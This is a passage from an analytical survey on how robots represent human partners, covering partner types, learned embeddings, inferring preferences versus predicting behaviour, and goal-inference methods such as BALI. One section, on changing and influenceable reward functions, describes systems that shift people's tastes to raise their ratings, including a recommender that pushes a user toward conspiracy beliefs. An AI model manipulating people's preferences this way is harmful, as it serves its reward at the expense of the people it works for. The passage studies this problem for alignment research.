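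Taken with the eight cases, this suggests using types when designers can list the differences that matter, such as joint limits, and predict how each would affect behaviour. Driving habits or cooking styles are harder to list, so a learned code is more attractive for them, provided there are enough varied partners to train it on.

### Combining the two

Many methods combine a discrete belief with continuous values, for example by giving each type adjustable parameters. *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage* (2020) explains that the distance a driver likes to keep from other cars at an intersection varies slightly over time, so a type with one fixed distance will miss some of that driver's behaviour. Albrecht and Stone (2019), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, estimate the parameters within each type along with the probabilities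 of the types. They found that updating just one type's parameters after each observation can be enough for good performance.

This would fix the earlier example, because the robot could hold a belief over every possible rate of slowing instead of choosing between 90% and 10%. If it began with all rates equally likely and the driver slowed in 12 of 20 merges, its belief would have a mean of 59% and a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. But the robot still couldn't represent a change in the rate, so a driver who slowed in the first 12 merges and in none of the last eight would get the same estimate.

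Neural networks can also produce the discrete belief. *RecBayes* (2025) trains a recurrent network on past interactions to output probabilities over known teams and tasks, and the method works even when the agent sees only part of what is happening. *PACT* (2025) keeps a continuous representation but uses contrastive learning to push apart the codes of different groups of teammates. It generally outperformed the other methods, including when the groups behaved very differently.

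Each combination removes some faults and leaves others:

| Combination | What it improves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Types with adjustable parameters | Fits partners who fall between fixed types | The partner's behaviour has a form that no type allows |
| Clusters in a learned space (TALENTS) | Nobody has to write the types, and strangers don't go through the encoder | One cluster always leads, even if none fits |
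| Particle filter over continuous weights (BAIT) | Keeps several explanations open and follows gradual change | The designer left out something the partner cares about |
| Encoder that outputs a distribution (RILI) | Shows when a prediction is ambiguous | The distribution may be narrow for a stranger |
| Network that outputs probabilities over teams (*RecBayes*) | Works with a partial view of the scene | The probabilities cover only known teams |

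None of these reliably detects a stranger by itself. A robot would still need to check its predictions against what the partner does, and to have a safe fallback when the predictions keep failing.

### Reading the variable

People can inspect and correct a list of capabilities. If a robot's estimate is "can't pick things up in the kitchen", its user can object. A learned cluster is harder to interpret because someone has to look at the behaviour in it and choose a name. That name may imply a motive that the data don't support, as "safe" did for the drilling workers.

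Researchers can partly interpret a continuous code after training. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, a linear classifier could predict from an agent's latent layer how far its software partner had got in training. The agent also behaved differently with more skilled partners. In one kitchen, it tended to put its onion in a pot that still needed two, apparently because it expected its partner to bring the other. These results are good evidence that the code contains information about skill, but the classifier needed skill labels, and no such labels exist for most of the differences between people.

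### Types and codes can both be preferences, or neither

A discrete variable can represent a preference, as with the drilling types that have their own reward functions, or a joint that won't turn. Continuous variables also differ in what they represent. The survey by Albrecht and Stone describes a 2004 model whose continuous weights represent how much a player cares about considerations such as fairness, while LILI's eight numbers described a robot striker that had no preferences.

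The formal definition of a type that Albrecht and colleagues use helps explain why the choice of format doesn't settle the matter. A type determines both a payoff function, which represents what the partner wants, and a strategy, which gives the probabilities of the partner's actions. The belief update uses only the strategy. Suppose one type yields out of courtesy and another out of fear, and both have the same strategy. No observation can then change the odds between them, so a robot that starts at 50–50 will still be at 50–50 after a thousand merges. A learned code likewise can't distinguish motives that produce the same behavior.

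## Whether the latent tells the robot what the person wants

People with different motives don't behave alike in every situation, so a latent can come closer to representing what someone wants if the evidence behind it rules some motives out. The eight cases differ a good deal in this respect:

| Case | What the latent has to fit | Whose reward is involved | What researchers checked it against | Reading this supports |
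|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling | Actions people demonstrated in the robot's role | The person's, inferred for each type | An expert's labels and a questionnaire | Preference estimate, for when to drill |
| Table carrying | Whether the person switches after a disagreement | The team's, written by designers | How many people switched, and trust ratings | Predictive state |
| Air hockey (LILI) | The robot's next states and rewards | The robot's | Blocks, and where the striker aimed | Predictive state |
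| Tag and towers (RILI) | The robot's rewards | The robot's | Catches and matching blocks | Predictive state |
| Lane merging (BAIT) | The driver's actions and the cars' positions | The driver's, in a form that designers chose | Forecast positions, and labels from the same model | Predictive state, or preferences if the driver model is right |
| Cooking games (TALENTS) | The partner's next actions | None in the latent, though a shared score trains the agent | Team scores and ratings | Predictive state |
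| Care robots (PALM) | The person's next movement, and the robot's success | One shared by the robot and a simulated person | Reward with new simulated users | A goal mixed with ability |
| Stroke rehabilitation | How well the patient reaches | A therapist's goals, written by designers | One therapist's decisions | Fatigue and ability |

The last row of the table covers only the stroke robot. The exoskeleton studies give better evidence than any row that a learned model can capture what a person prefers, because they fit a model to wearers' own choices between settings and then test it on further choices.

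### The case for each reading

What people do depends partly on what they want, so a model that predicts their behaviour well in enough different situations must learn something about what they want. The care robot can't do its job unless z encodes where the itch is. Nikolaidis and colleagues had people demonstrate the actions they wanted the drilling robot to take.

The case for the predictive reading is that most of the training signals in the table don't include the person's reward, and LILI learned a useful latent for a striker that had no preferences.

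Researchers' terms make the two readings easy to confuse. Xie and colleagues define z as a representation of the other agent's policy, but also call it a hidden intention. Sagheb and colleagues call a user's reward function "their latent strategy" when describing someone else's model.

### Two cups

A robot watches a user take the left of two cups. It considers two explanations and starts by treating them as equally likely: the user prefers the left cup, or can't reach the right one. Both explanations predict the left cup with probability 0.9, so

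P(prefers left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5.

After a hundred mornings like this, the probability will still be 0.5. The robot will forecast the next morning very well but will have learned nothing about which cup the user prefers.

The robot then puts the right cup within reach. Someone who prefers the left cup will still take it with probability 0.9. The other explanation was only about reach and implies nothing about taste, so the robot gives each cup a probability of 0.5. If the user now takes the right cup,

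P(could not reach) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.83.

If the user takes the left cup instead, the probability that they prefer it rises to 0.64, and after three such mornings it is about 0.85.

If the robot puts the right cup back where it was, both explanations again predict the left cup with probability 0.9. Representing the difference between them would therefore not improve the predictions of an encoder trained only on the original layout. This is how a code can mix ability with preference, as the care robot's does, and still predict well.

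Moving the cup can also mislead the robot. The user might take it out of politeness, because the robot seems to be offering it, or because it is now nearer. Placing both cups at the same distance and swapping their sides from day to day would help rule this out.

### Numbers without a value scale

A learned embedding has a further problem, because its numbers have no fixed meaning. Suppose an encoder assigns three users the values 1, 2 and 3, and a decoder turns these into forecasts of how often each user will take the left cup. Now replace every z with

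h(z) = −z³,

which gives −1, −8 and −27, and have the decoder undo this change before it makes a forecast:

Dec′(h(z)) = Dec(h⁻¹(h(z))) = Dec(z).

All the forecasts stay the same, so the prediction loss does too. But the order of the users has reversed, and the gaps between them, which were equal, are now 7 and 19. Any other relabelling that the decoder can undo would also leave the loss unchanged. The prediction loss therefore doesn't make a higher z mean that someone likes a cup more, or make twice the distance mean twice the difference in taste.

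The bell-curve penalty in RILI, TALENTS and PALM discourages many relabellings because they would distort the distribution of z. But flipping the sign of an axis doesn't change the penalty, so the direction of an axis is still arbitrary.

Reward functions have a milder version of this freedom. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number is harmless, because the order of preferences stays the same.

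An embedding can still contain information about preferences. Researchers could collect people's choices between cups and train a second model to predict those choices from z. The second model's output would have a value scale, but that scale would come from the choices.

### Behaviour that fits any reward

Moving the cups worked because the robot assumed that people tend to take what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann show what happens without such an assumption. They consider an agent with a perfect predictive state, meaning that it already knows what a person will do in every situation, and ask whether this knowledge reveals the person's reward function.

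They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

p(R) = π.

The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy.

A user who always takes the left cup might want it and choose well, want the right cup and always choose the worst option, or want neither and act out of habit. Moving the cups can't distinguish the first case from the second, because those two users would make the same choice in every layout.

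Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to that program, so "wants the right cup and chooses badly" is about as simple as "wants the left cup and chooses well". The explanation that the person acts by rote is also among the simplest.

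A realistic account of a person would be much longer, because it has to include their biases and how strong each one is. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Their argument that realistic accounts are always more complex is mostly qualitative, and they present it as a conjecture. The result that any reward can fit any policy doesn't depend on it.

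A modest assumption is often enough to get round the problem. In the noisily rational model, a user who takes the left cup 90% of the time when both are within reach has

β · (r_left − r_right) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2.

To conclude that the user prefers the left cup, we have to assume that β is positive, which just means that people are more likely to take what they prefer. If β could be negative, the user might prefer either cup. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative* because we can't get it from observation alone. They think people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

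A robot that asks people directly what they want also has to assume that they mostly mean what they say. An answer like "the left one, please" is behaviour too, so any reward function could fit it if paired with a strange enough planner. The assumption is safe when the robot asks which cup someone wants, but less so for harder questions, where even the order of the questions can change people's answers.

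The theorem is therefore a weak objection to estimating preferences in general, but a strong one to inferring them from a latent that has no model of how people choose. Even with such a model, the estimate can still be poor. If a user reaches left every morning out of habit, a noisily rational model will treat the habit as a strong preference, because it models errors as random.

### When the robot changes what people want

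So far, the user's taste in cups has stayed the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to people whose tastes change. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person evaluates events. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), and the transition function becomes

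T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The system's action a can therefore change how the person judges its later actions. Carroll and colleagues count this as influence if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

Sagheb and colleagues instead define influence by the person's policy and the robot's reward. Under their definition, a robot car that cuts in and makes a driver brake has influenced the driver, even if what the driver wants hasn't changed. A robot that gradually gave someone a taste for strong coffee, without increasing its own reward, would count as influencing them only under Carroll and colleagues' definition.

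Suppose the user rates a morning with the left cup at 6 and one with the right cup at 2. If the robot brings only the right cup, the user gets used to it after three mornings and rates it at 8 from then on. These are the totals over ten mornings:

| Ratings that count | Always bring left | Always bring right |
|---|---|---|
| The user's rating each morning | 60 | 62 |
| The user's original ratings | 60 | 20 |
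| The user's final ratings | 60 | 80 |

Even a robot that knew the user's ratings perfectly every morning would have to choose one of the three rows, and under two of them its best plan is to change the user's taste. An accurate preference estimate doesn't protect people from this, and a robot that knows how tastes change can plan the change better.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the system's first push at −100, but once he has changed, he rates each further push at +100. His ratings total +100 by the third step, so a system that adds up the ratings he gives at each moment will push him.

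Using only the original ratings would protect Bob, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his ratings, the system would work to keep him one. Relying on them can also make people miserable. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the system encourages him to become one, and he then hates it. For the same reason, there would need to be a way to revise the advance agreement in which a rested rehabilitation patient decides how the robot should treat later requests for help.

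Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is doing nothing.

Planning over a shorter period removes some of the incentive to influence people, as it did for the version of LILI that considered only the current round. It can't remove all of the incentive, because some influence is rewarded immediately. For example, clickbait gets a click now, and a system that plans only one step ahead won't account for the trust it loses later.

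A robot can also work against people without changing what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent manipulates someone when it pushes them into situations where their behaviour is bad for their own reward. The tag game in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* would be an example if the robot did draw players to places where it could catch them more easily.

### When prediction is enough

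Xie and colleagues argue that a high-level representation of another agent's policy is often enough for coordination. They point out that people drive and walk among others without modelling every detail of what they will do. A car about to merge must predict whether the driver behind will brake, but the driver's reasons rarely change what the car should do in the next two seconds.

Sinha and Mahajan's conditions for acting on a summary support this argument mathematically. If a latent meets them, knowing what the person wants can raise the robot's score only by helping the robot predict its own observations and reward.

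This is a good reason not to estimate preferences when the robot keeps meeting situations like those in its data and its reward already covers what people have at stake. Air hockey meets both conditions. Moving a cup violates the first condition because the old forecast no longer applies, and steering people often violates the second. In pilot studies for the table-carrying work, several people wanted to impose their own preferences on the robot, and Nikolaidis and colleagues report that people lost trust in a robot that didn't adapt.

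Prediction also isn't enough when the robot chooses an outcome for someone, such as what they eat, unless its reward is the person's own rating of the result. A robot that predicts those ratings well has learned what the person likes, at least among the things they have tried. So the source of the reward matters more than whether the latent is a type or an embedding.

### Asking what someone is making

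Some recent robots try to find out people's goals directly. In one example, a person says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and puts water on to boil. Neither the words nor the action shows which dish they have in mind. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called BALI that combines the two kinds of evidence.

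After each action, a language model proposes dishes that the person might be making and scores how well each one fits what they have said and done. Nobody has to list the dishes in advance. The robot then looks a few steps ahead and chooses an action that suits the likely dishes and the person's stated wishes. It asks a question when

H(g) / log n > C(t),

where H(g) is the entropy of its belief over n possible dishes. The left side is 1 when all the dishes are equally likely and 0 when the robot is certain. C(t) is the cost of interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum.

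With four dishes at probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the left side is 0.68. The robot would ask a question if the cost had fallen to 0.5, but not if it had just asked one and the cost was still 0.9. It picks the question it expects to reduce the entropy most. For example, "Do you want something warm or chilled?" separates oatmeal from a parfait.

The researchers ran 967 simulated sessions, in which the person was making one of 30 recipes and the robot didn't know the list:

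| Method | Steps at which the top guess was right | Unnecessary steps per session |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 50% | 11.8 |
| Dialogue only (an earlier method, GOOD) | 57% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 58% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small language model | 75% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, large language model | 79% | 3.1 |

When it asked no questions, BALI was hardly better than the dialogue method at naming the dish, but it took far fewer unnecessary steps. A robot can be helpful without knowing the exact dish, because many early steps are the same for several recipes. Most of the improvement in naming the dish came from asking questions, and the robot needed only about two per session.

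Ghose and colleagues report that, with questions, the last wrong guess came only 6–7% of the way through a session. This is hard to reconcile with guesses being right at 75% or 79% of steps, because it implies they were right at more than 90%.

The simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their minds. Three members of the research group who hadn't worked on the project also tried a real robot, then named their dish and flagged any actions that didn't fit it. One participant asked for "something healthy". The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl and inferred from the answer that they were making a salad, but the participant flagged one of its later steps as a mistake. Comparing the robot's guess with what the person says is the right kind of check, but three sessions are too few to show how well the method works.

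A request for something healthy is closer to a preference than a guess of "salad" is. The robot can use it to rank dishes that nobody has made yet or that weren't available when the person spoke. But the ranking depends on what the language model treats as healthy, and the person may disagree.

### Setting up a revealing choice

Asking people what they want isn't always practical, because they may be in the middle of another conversation or have a disability that makes it hard to explain. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, from the same Yale group, describes a robot that sets up situations in which the person's next action will show their goal.

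The robot starts with a fixed list of goals and a collection of ways to pursue each one. For any state s, it calculates how much the goals disagree about what the person will do next:

M(s) = Σ D(π̄ᵢ, π̄ⱼ).

The sum runs over every pair of goals. π̄ᵢ gives the probabilities of the person's next action, averaged over the ways of pursuing goal i, and D measures how different two sets of probabilities are. States with a high total are called *critical decision points*.

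Salad and stew, for example, share many ingredients. Once these are all on the bench, the person has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, so the robot fetches the remaining ingredients and leaves that step to them. Its planner also favours actions that suit many recipes, so its help is less likely to be wasted if its guess is wrong.

In simulated cooking with 30 recipes, the new method took an average of 0.7 more steps than necessary. A method that chose actions to gain as much information as possible took 7.0 extra steps, and one that updated its belief without seeking out decision points took 11.0. In two demonstrations with a real robot, where one of the researchers played the cook, the new method took one and three extra steps, while the alternatives took between seven and ten.

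The group also tested the idea in hide-and-seek, where the person doesn't want to reveal anything. The robot shows itself so that the hider dodges towards a decision point, then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. With real robots, it caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. Searching at random took 39 steps longer, and chasing directly took 24 longer. Again, a researcher controlled the hider and followed one of the routes in the robot's collection.

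Like the cup-moving robot, these robots change the situation until different explanations predict different actions. But they can distinguish only between the explanations on their list, all of which are goals. If someone uses the bowl because the pan is too heavy to lift, the robot will conclude that they are making a salad. The researchers assume that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal throughout. The real-robot trials couldn't test those assumptions because a researcher played the person.

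### Tests of the preference reading

If a latent is a preference estimate, it should support correct predictions in situations where a forecast based on past behaviour would fail. Researchers could test this in several ways:

- Offer something new. Before the user sees a third cup, record where the robot ranks it, then let the user choose. The robot should do better than guessing the most popular cup every time. If tastes are evenly split between two cups, it would get at least 15 of 20 people right by luck only about 2% of the time.
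- Change what people can do without changing what they want. If participants put on a resistance band, the robot's forecast of their movements should change, but its ranking of the cups should not.
- Change what people want without changing what they can do. Researchers could privately promise half the participants a bonus for using the right cup. Once everyone has had a chance to choose, the estimate should move for that half and stay put for the others.
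- Ask people to rank the options before they see the robot's estimate, and keep their answers out of its training data. Labels derived from the robot's own model, like those in the lane-merging study, are not a substitute.
- If the robot influences people, measure their preferences before they meet it, and compare any later change with a group that never uses it. Then explain to the people who did use it what it was doing, and let them choose again at no cost.

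Among the neural latents in the table, PALM came closest to this kind of test, because some of its new users had itches in places that were absent from training. PALM did better with these users than the recurrent network did, so the robot had probably learned something about where an unfamiliar person wanted to be scratched. But these users were simulated, and the researchers had given each of them an itch.
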